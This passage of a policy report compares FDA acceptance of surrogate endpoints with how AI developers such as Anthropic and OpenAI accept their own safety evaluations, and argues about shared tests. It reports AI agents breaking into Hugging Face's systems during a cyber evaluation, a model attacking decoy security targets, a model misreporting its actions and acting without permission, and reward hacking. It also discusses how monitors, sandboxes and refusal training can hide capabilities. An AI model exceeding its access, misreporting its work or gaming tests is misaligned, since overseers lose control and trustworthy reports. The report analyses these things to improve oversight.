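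- The pooled trials did not include CAR-T therapies, which use engineered immune cells, so the FDA doesn't know whether the findings apply to them.
- Each sponsor has to validate its own assay.

The guidance is still a draft, and even a final version would not bind the FDA. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that commenters asked for more examples of appropriate use and for an extension to other blood cancers. The surrogate table lists MRD for one type of leukaemia but not yet for myeloma.

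In August 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb's iberdomide became the first drug approved on this endpoint for returning or resistant myeloma. The company reports that 41 per cent of the 207 patients who took iberdomide with two other drugs had a complete response and no detectable MRD, compared with 21 per cent of the 213 patients who took a standard three-drug combination. The approval is accelerated, so the company still has to confirm a clinical benefit. Progression-free survival is also a primary endpoint of the trial, and the company plans to present those results in December 2026. They will show whether the MRD endpoint correctly predicted a benefit in progression-free survival for this drug.

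Iberdomide is the first approved drug in its class, so it was a harder test of carry-over than a fourth drug that raises dystrophin. The company could rely on a link between MRD and patients' outcomes that others had established with many trials of other drugs. Supporters of qualification want companies to be able to do this, and here it happened without MRD being qualified.

The informal route for MRD and the formal route for BMD both relied on pooled trials from many sponsors and on a public decision about what those trials showed. The informal route wasn't clearly faster. Myeloma researchers standardised the definition of an MRD response in 2016, ten years before the iberdomide approval, while the BMD project took twelve years.

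But an outsider can't start the informal route. The FDA chose to analyse its own data on MRD and to call the committee meeting, and a patient group with a promising biomarker has no right to ask for either. Friends of Cancer Research describes acceptance by precedent as informal and less predictable than the other routes, and says it often requires a lot of data sharing.

It is also unclear what a sponsor would have to show to use MRD in a new disease or with a new assay. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy wants the FDA to explain this, and suggests describing a few common situations, such as moving a biomarker to another disease or another stage of the same disease. For each, the FDA would state which earlier evidence still counts and which questions usually need new data. That would be more useful than a longer list of accepted endpoints.

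### The rare disease pilot

The Rare Disease Endpoint Advancement pilot falls between acceptance for one drug and a decision for everyone. It began under the version of PDUFA passed in 2022, and PDUFA VIII would continue it. Sponsors get extra advice from the FDA and in return accept that the agency may present their endpoints publicly.

The endpoint remains tied to one company's drug, and Collins and colleagues note that taking part may not lead to qualification. They think this may be enough for rare diseases, which makes sense because only one or two other companies may ever need the same endpoint, and a worked example could save them a good deal of time. The same approach would help much less with MRD or circulating tumour DNA, where the main problem is that no single sponsor has enough data.

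It is hard to judge how well the exchange works in practice, because neither Collins and colleagues nor the Federation of American Scientists names an endpoint from the pilot that a second company has since used. The federation suggests expanding the pilot to develop ways to validate new endpoints and to tell the public how strong the evidence is. At present, a company can get help with an endpoint even if nobody else will be able to check its link to patients' outcomes.

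### What the next sponsor receives

A later sponsor can draw on the FDA's earlier acceptance, the agency's reasons for it, and the data behind those reasons.

| Source of acceptance | The FDA's commitment to later sponsors | Public reasoning | Data available to later sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of one drug | None | The FDA's reviews of the drug | Published results, unless the first sponsor shares more |
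| Entry in the surrogate table | None, the FDA decides case by case | None | None |
| Pooled trials followed by guidance | Non-binding advice | Advisory committee papers and the guidance | Published pooled results |
| Rare disease pilot | None | Examples in guidance or at workshops | Whatever the sponsor agrees to release |
| Qualification | Acceptance within the context of use | A summary and redacted reviews | The parts of the submission that the FDA posts |

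A sponsor needs more of this when its drug differs more from the earlier ones. The makers of the later dystrophin drugs needed to know little more than that the FDA had accepted the endpoint. A company with a new kind of drug for Fabry disease would need to know why the FDA treated the first two kinds differently. A company that wanted to use MRD for a CAR-T therapy would need trial data, because the existing analyses don't cover such treatments.

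Data are the hardest of the three to pass on. Yang and colleagues note that when a sponsor develops an outcome assessment entirely within one drug programme, the supporting data are tied to the drug's protected data. Another company can use them only if the owner publishes them or gives permission, and the owner may be a direct competitor.

The FDA's work on MRD suggests a way to avoid this problem. The agency can pool the data it already holds from many sponsors and publish the overall result without showing any company another company's files. The biomarker incubator applies the same idea to kidney safety. But each analysis requires time from specialists, who are in short supply at the FDA, and the agency can pool only what sponsors have measured and submitted.

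Friends of Cancer Research also proposes a less ambitious step, in which FDA reviewers would keep a running assessment of a biomarker during their meetings with a sponsor. They would record how good the assay is, how plausible the biology is, how well the biomarker relates to patients' outcomes, and what evidence is missing. The next reviewer to consider the biomarker would at least know what an earlier colleague had concluded. Other companies would benefit less, since much of the assessment would concern unapproved drugs, and the FDA could not publish those parts without the sponsor's permission.

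## How AI developers' safety documents accept evaluations now

When a drug company reuses an endpoint from an earlier approval, FDA reviewers decide how much the earlier decision counts, whereas AI companies mostly decide this for themselves. A developer picks the tests, compares the results with its own thresholds, and explains in a system card why it thinks the model is safe enough to release.

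In September 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons. The same month, OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's claim about novel weapons

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous the model could be. It divides the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two levels. A model with CB-1 capabilities can help people make weapons that already exist, while CB-2 concerns new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

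Anthropic's main argument compares Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had described in a card three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, and it had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered reasons Mythos 5.1 did not qualify for CB-2. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can stand in for scarce human experts. It made a similar argument in July, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5.

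This saves work and is sensible for two similar models. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too, just as one mistaken decision about dystrophin would undermine four drug approvals. In June, Anthropic had found the decision about Mythos 5 much less clear than those about earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

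Small differences can also add up. Suppose each of five new models is 5 per cent more capable than the one before. The fifth would be about 28 per cent more capable than the original model, although no single comparison would look alarming.

In his review *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the comparison, provided that a lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. They might, since an attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. He also notes that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology. He says Anthropic considered Opus 5 weaker overall because it wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. Better prompts might partly correct these weaknesses, since they lie in how the model carries out tasks rather than in what it knows. A claim that relies on them needs evidence of thorough elicitation.

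Anthropic chose the tests and decided which weaknesses would keep a model below CB-2. It also wrote the threshold and has changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes since the previous report. A company can have good reasons for such a change, for instance if nobody could test the old wording, but a drug sponsor can't change the legal standard of evidence between two of its applications.

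The policy has also come to rely more on judgement. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version adopted in February puts less weight on tests that rule a dangerous capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. One reason is that the model had "saturated" many of the concrete tests, scoring so high that they could no longer measure improvement. A saturated test cannot support a claim that a model lacks an ability, so the argument has to depend more on expert opinion.

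The hardest claim to establish is that a model that does poorly on these tests could not help someone create a new weapon. Nobody can ethically run the trial that would settle this, so the tests are like surrogate endpoints with no clinical outcome to check them against.

Anthropic has some evidence from real use. In a September 2026 report on misuse, it described blocking several scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. In one case, a scientist used Claude while preparing a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The scientist wanted to create mutations that would make the virus more transmissible and better able to evade the immune system. Anthropic could not always tell weapons research from medical research, and blocked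 the activity as a precaution.

Such cases show what people try to do with a model, which helps in deciding what to test. But they can't confirm the CB-2 claim, because none of the biological cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and when Anthropic blocks a user, nobody finds out how far that user would have gotten with the model's help.

Outsiders did test Opus 5.5 before its release, but the best-documented test concerned a different risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the model for ten business days. It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies (METR, 2026). METR was not paid, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) also names Frontier Design as an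 outside evaluator, but does not explain what Frontier Design tested. The card's executive summary cites external testing to support its conclusion about AI research, but not its conclusion about weapons.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, so it does not rely on the CB-2 claim alone. If the claim is wrong about the model's abilities, attackers would not automatically have access to them. The company also acknowledges that current evaluations cannot find every failure before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

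### OpenAI's claim about cyberattacks

The highest level in OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, is "Critical". A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of those flaws). A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

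OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI had reached that view the night before, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

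Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, allowing it to reproduce answers instead of working them out. So OpenAI built its own version of the test with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

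In further expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This evidence is easier to interpret than Anthropic's evidence on weapons because the test is close to the harm. A tester can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds. The threshold refers to "many" protected systems, while OpenAI describes a browser and an operating system, so some inference is still needed. But a skilled attacker who can break into both can probably break into others.

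The two companies were also trying to support opposite conclusions, and a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs stronger evidence than a claim that it has one. One successful attack proves that a model can carry it out, while a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. If OpenAI had overestimated Astra, the result would have been unnecessary delay and some frustrated customers, but if Anthropic has underestimated Opus 5.5, the public bears much of the risk.

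OpenAI also had to support the claim that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a set of tests using "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help. Other safeguards have to catch the 8.5 per cent that Astra did not refuse.

OpenAI built another test after an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. It added decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test to detect a failure it already understood, so Astra could still misbehave in some way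 that nobody has yet built a decoy for.

*Path to Astra* mentions outside red-teaming (attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards) but doesn't name an outside evaluator or the experts who assessed the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. So the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough also run the company that wants to sell the model.

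Developers sometimes decide against a release. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is decent evidence that OpenAI's own tests can lead it to cancel a release. But to judge whether the next model deserves release, an outsider would also need to know what test results would have been good enough.

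### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deploying a system. OpenAI wants to use them earlier, while it is still training a model. On 29 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The guidelines do not cover how OpenAI's staff or customers use the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

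The guidelines have three parts. The first, alignment training, is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and they should penalise models that exploit flaws in a task. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which training cannot go ahead.

The second part is containment, which keeps the model away from anything it could damage. OpenAI recommends having partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox, the closed environment where training takes place, and then fixing any gaps they find.

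The third part is monitoring. Developers should watch the model's actions live, automatically pause a run when something looks dangerous, and keep tamper-proof records of those actions.

Most of these are precautions, and a safety case also needs evidence that they work. The attacks on the sandbox could provide some, because they show whether a capable model can get out. For monitoring, OpenAI asks for high "recall", the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches. If a model attempts 1,000 harmful actions and the monitor catches 99 per cent, it misses ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage those ten could do. A safety case would have to estimate this damage and explain why the developer should trust the estimate.

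OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Mowshowitz doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks carrying them out in full would be a big improvement on current practice.

By November OpenAI was saying that it had already introduced safety cases. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them. So OpenAI would accept its own safety cases, much as it accepts its own evaluations now.

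Anthropic's Risk Report is closer to the usual form of a safety case. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, sets out eight numbered claims and divides some of them into narrower ones. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report also lists reasons the argument might fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. It includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly an independent check.

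Anthropic then reuses its evidence for its own later models. For misalignment risk, the Opus 5.5 card refers back to the August report instead of repeating the whole argument. According to *Section 2*, the current policy requires Anthropic to discuss how a new model affects the previous report if the model is significantly more capable. Anthropic decides whether a model is significantly more capable.

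### Tests that both companies use

The table compares the tests described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's September documents. The documents cover leading models from the same month, so the tests had similar abilities to measure. The OpenAI column comes from *Path to Astra*, an announcement with less detail than a system card. Two companies can't represent the whole industry, and the table leaves out many minor tests.

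| | Anthropic (Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| Built in-house | Automated audit of behaviour in simulated scenarios; internal measures of how much AI speeds up research | Newer version of ExploitBench; decoy targets based on ExploitGym; test of whether the model gets around a blocked action |
| Run by outsiders | METR on AI research; Frontier Design, subject not stated | Red-teaming by testers whom OpenAI doesn't name |
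| Used by both companies | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | ExploitBench, ExploitGym |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shares two tests with OpenAI's announcement, both of them about cybersecurity. Using the same tests might make the companies' results comparable, as a common endpoint does for two drugs.

The overlap is smaller in practice than it looks. OpenAI stopped trusting its perfect score on ExploitBench and turned to a newer version that it had built itself. It used ExploitGym to test whether a model would break the rules, whereas cyber evaluations are normally meant to test whether a model can do the task. In the FDA's terms, that is a different context of use. A good result on ExploitGym could mean that the model is weak or that it is well behaved, and a reader would need to know which.

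Results also depend on the conditions of the test. OpenAI's published results on its version of ExploitBench come from Astra with the broader access OpenAI gives approved security specialists. The ordinary product refuses much of this work and would probably score lower. Both scores could be correct, but only the published one is a good measure of what the model can do.

### Two public endorsements and two withdrawals

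SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, may be the closest AI has come to a publicly accepted test. It gives a model real problems from software projects and runs automatic tests on its solutions. OpenAI published the 500 tasks in August 2024, after human reviewers had checked them, to correct faults in an earlier benchmark. Developers then widely reported their scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI also tracks progress in this kind of programming under its Preparedness Framework, so the benchmark was relevant to safety as well as marketing.

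On 23 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated. Its tasks came from public software projects, which developers also use as training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. It found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them, according to the blog Useful Machines. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, and there may be more among those OpenAI did not audit. Some tests rejected working solutions.

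Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while a test that rejects correct solutions makes it look less capable. Underestimating a model is usually more dangerous in a safety case, because it could help a developer claim that the model lacks an ability it has. The faulty problems may also partly explain why progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and a model that failed all 82 faulty problems and solved all the others would score about 84 per cent.

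To avoid these problems, the data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and more varied, with code that models had not yet seen (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). But in July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation after less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks, according to the news site NeuronFeed, so roughly 220 of them would be broken.

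Some of the coding benchmark's automatic tests were too strict, and some of its task descriptions were too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history instead of working them out. OpenAI warned in its audit that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

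Other organisations had adopted SWE-bench Pro in the meantime. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, put it on a public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the group checked its set-up by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This usefully showed that two groups could run the test and get the same answer, but it could not reveal that many of the tasks were faulty, because both groups used the same tasks. Fakhouri complained of a similar confusion in the FDA's programme between measuring something accurately and measuring something informative.

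### How an endorsement differs from qualification

OpenAI's recommendations influenced what other developers reported, but unlike an FDA qualification, they gave nobody a right to rely on the results. A developer that reported a good score on SWE-bench Pro in March 2026 could not require anyone to accept it as evidence. When OpenAI changed its mind in July, other developers did not have to stop using the benchmark or revise their earlier claims.

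OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because its own models competed on the test that it recommended and later decided was no longer good enough. The FDA has institutional interests too, but it doesn't sell drugs. OpenAI's interest doesn't mean its audits were biased, and it deserves credit for publishing faults in a benchmark it had built itself. But if a competitor's model had been in the lead at the time, people could reasonably have wondered about OpenAI's motive.

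The audits that found the worst faults also came after the recommendations, whereas the FDA reviews the evidence before it qualifies a tool. The FDA's procedure might have caught tests that rejected correct solutions, since a reviewer could have asked for a sample of failed tasks. It would have helped much less with contamination, which gets worse after a benchmark becomes public. If qualifying SWE-bench Pro had taken the FDA's usual five or more years, models would almost certainly have become too capable for the benchmark to be useful before the decision.

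OpenAI's speed was an advantage here. A company that runs a test every few weeks soon notices when the results stop making sense, and it can change its advice without a hearing. Any public body that qualified AI evaluations would also need a way to withdraw them quickly.

Developers seem to want something more formal than blog posts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI has also called for common benchmarks and risk assessments across countries. But it does not want these standards to lead automatically to licences or compulsory approval, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

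OpenAI's latest proposal includes a candidate for a shared measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards are good enough whenever a new model is about to pass an agreed limit on capability. The proposal would set these limits mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

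Perplexity has some appeal because it doesn't depend on a few hundred tasks that may turn out to be broken. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated the published results for its own models with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

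## The case for accepting AI evaluations one developer at a time, and the case for qualifying them for all

An outside reviewer could judge a developer's tests separately for each safety case, or judge a test once for all developers. Both approaches have supporters in AI, but their arguments are mostly about safety cases, auditors and standards bodies, so applying them to individual tests requires some inference from the drug record.

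### One developer at a time

A safety case concerns one system in one setting. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition under which it must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Suppose two models both score 70 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. One company sells its model to anyone. The other supplies only a few hospitals and has its own staff review every suspicious conversation. The first company has much more to explain, although the scores are the same. A public decision about the test would settle what a score of 70 per cent means, but each company would still have to make most of its safety argument itself.

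*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defends safety cases partly on the grounds that a developer can choose the methods that best suit its system. Buhl and colleagues expect that flexibility to keep safety cases useful even if AI continues to develop rapidly. This is an argument against publicly qualifying tests only if developers would use a qualified test instead of better ones. Experience with drug development gives some reason to worry about that, if the Federation of American Scientists is right that companies treat any listed surrogate endpoint as accepted.

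The arguments developers need to make also change as models improve. Buhl and colleagues suggest a developer could argue that a current model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For a much more dangerous model, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm. OpenAI has already changed its argument in this way for cyberattacks. Once it concluded that Astra could break into well-protected systems, its case for release depended on the safeguards, and a better test of Astra's hacking ability would have added little. By the time a slow public body qualifies a capability test, the leading developers might no longer need it.

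Testing methods also change quickly. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first, then help after the user gradually changes the context. A public body that had qualified a refusal rate a year earlier would now have to reconsider it.

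Some of the most useful evidence exists only inside one company. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, who will work with its internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
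- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it when OpenAI's own staff used them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

To assess the first and third claims, Apollo needs OpenAI's training data and its records of what the models did. No standard test could replace those records. The other evaluators have their own questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI says the first assessments complement its safety cases.

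An FDA review division has a similar advantage over a qualification committee, because it sees the whole file on one drug. Like a drug sponsor, OpenAI can also share its secrets with a few people who have agreed to keep them.

This privacy limits what everyone else can learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms seem fair, but they won't help readers judge whether OpenAI's models are safer than Anthropic's. For that, evaluators would need to ask both companies the same questions with similar access. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of Sam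 Altman's September promise to give them the same access as employees.

### One decision for everyone

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made the best-known proposal for common tests. In July 2026 he called for a standards body that would test every frontier model for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would pay for the new body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats.

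Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its assessment protocol was "effective and robust", models would have to pass it before release in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. So Hassabis, like the FDA, wants evidence about the test before anyone has to rely on it. He also accepts that tests must change, and wants a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

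Common tests would make results comparable. In September 2026, six technology companies promised in an accord with the White House to have outsiders assess their safety controls. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment or what independence requires, so two of the companies could keep the promise through assessments of vastly different rigour. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the problem is real, because an evaluator could agree to examine only a few risks and a customer could mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

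A public body could also expose a weak test for everyone at once. If a regulator had qualified SWE-bench Pro and then withdrawn the qualification, every safety case that relied on the test would have needed new evidence.

The best reason for common tests may be that they would stop developers from choosing their own measure. Suppose there are five tests of one dangerous ability, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly making a dangerous model look safe. If the errors are independent, a developer that runs all five and reports only the most favourable result has a 41 per cent chance of making such a model look safe. If a regulator required the model to pass all five, the chance would be 1 in 100,000. Real tests share weaknesses, so the first figure is too high and the second far too low, but the gap comes entirely from who decides which results count. Even an honest developer could choose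 badly, if it believes that the most reassuring test is also the most relevant.

FDA-style qualification wouldn't solve this problem, because it is voluntary for drug sponsors, and an AI developer with the same freedom could ignore a qualified test that made its model look dangerous. To prevent this, somebody would have to require particular tests, as Hassabis eventually wants. Requiring tests takes much more power than publishing a list of acceptable ones.

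If everyone must use the same protocol, its flaws affect everyone's results. Including several tests from different groups would partly address this. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to admit several evaluation organisations across the main risk areas and to let them report where they disagree. The letter is about evaluators, but the reasoning also applies to tests. If two good tests gave opposite results, a regulator would at least know to investigate.

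Other proposals resemble the FDA's approval of drugs more than its qualification of biomarkers. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that governments seriously consider approval regulation, under which a developer would need official permission to release a frontier model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. Creating such a regulator would not settle which route evaluations should take, because the regulator could accept them one application at a time, as the FDA usually does with biomarkers, or qualify them for all developers.

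Not everyone in the industry wants a body like the one Hassabis proposed to set common standards. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against creating one, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the companies did not agree on what the standards should be.

### Who would pay

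Free-riding should be less of an obstacle in AI than in drug development, because outside groups already build tests and publish the results. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. The benchmarks include tests for chemical and biological risks and for "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of completing its task.

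Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so the tracker is useful advertising. The results can still be sound, but a company may stop paying for a free service when it no longer attracts customers. A public body that relied on such tests would need a plan for keeping them up to date.

There are also few developers to organise. Six companies signed the White House accord, and one was Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. If five developers split the cost of a test equally, each could use it for all its models. Anthropic published two system cards within three weeks in September, so a developer might use a test many times in a year. A drug company with one or two relevant programmes benefits much less from a qualified biomarker.

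After building a test, someone still has to establish what its scores predict, as with bone density. For the troubleshooting test, researchers might ask amateurs to attempt harmless laboratory tasks with help from different models, then check whether the models with higher scores helped more. They would need laboratories, volunteers and several months, and newer models might be out before they finished.

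A leaderboard can't supply this evidence, however many models it covers. Gray Swan reports that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of reward hacking, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. Readers can use these figures to rank the models, but not to judge whether 0.7 per cent is low enough for a model that runs a company's computer systems without supervision.

The comparison with drugs is therefore more encouraging about the cost of writing tests than about the cost of validating them. Developers could easily afford validation studies, but each would prefer the others to pay. An industry levy, like the funding that Hassabis proposes for his standards body, would avoid this problem only if every leading developer had to contribute, because a company that stayed out of a voluntary levy could still learn from the published results.

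### What happens when a test becomes public

An AI test can stop working once it is public because models may be trained on its contents (contamination), whereas an FDA paper about a liver enzyme doesn't change how a patient's liver behaves.

A developer that knows a test's questions can train its model to refuse them, which lowers its score. The lower score helps a developer that wants to show that its model lacks an ability, whereas a score inflated by contamination does not. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a certain kind of dangerous problem, and training has made it refuse 30 per cent of the questions in a public test. If the refused questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its score falls to 28 per cent, though it can still solve 40 per cent of new problems. The model can also learn these refusals by accident, if somebody includes the published questions in the examples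 that teach it what to refuse.

Publication can cause problems for biomarkers too. Once regulators accept bone density as an endpoint, companies have a reason to look for drugs that raise it, but a drug can do that without preventing fractures, as fluoride did. Developing a drug takes years, though, while a company can retrain an AI model within weeks.

The public disclosure that Congress required for drug development tools would be a bad idea for many AI tests. A public body could instead publish an AI evaluation's context of use, the test conditions and the evidence for what a score means, but keep the questions secret. The national security exception in Section 507 is a limited precedent for this approach.

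Keeping the test secret would make the public record less useful to critics, because only people with permission could look for faults in the questions. Anyone with enough expertise could have inspected the tasks in SWE-bench Pro and found that some of them rejected correct solutions. The body would probably have to give independent reviewers access to the secret test under a confidentiality agreement and publish their criticisms without the questions.

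Developers have their own reasons for secrecy. A test of biological weapons knowledge may contain information that nobody should publish, and a description of how testers defeated a safeguard may help an attacker do the same. These reasons favour keeping the questions secret, but they don't explain why a developer should also withhold how many attempts a model had or whether its safeguards were switched on.

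### Whether anyone has the authority

FDA qualification has value because the agency that qualifies a tool also decides on every new drug. A company can doubt whether individual reviewers will honour a qualification, but it knows that the FDA will make the decision. The table compares the main AI measures.

| Measure | Must developers take part? | Who chooses the tests? | What does a public body accept? |
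|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | The measure leaves this open | Nothing |
| Federal review before release, June 2026 | No | Not public | Not public |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if they are large enough | The developer | Nothing, but an auditor checks compliance |
| California SB 813 | No | The verification organisation proposes them | The organisation |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | The measure leaves this open | The auditor's registration |
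| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable models | The developer, until a common standard applies | A standard that developers can follow |

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. Under the accord, a company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it creates no legal duties, penalties or government certification. It also sets no technical standards for what auditors must test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but the accord specifies no single testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*.

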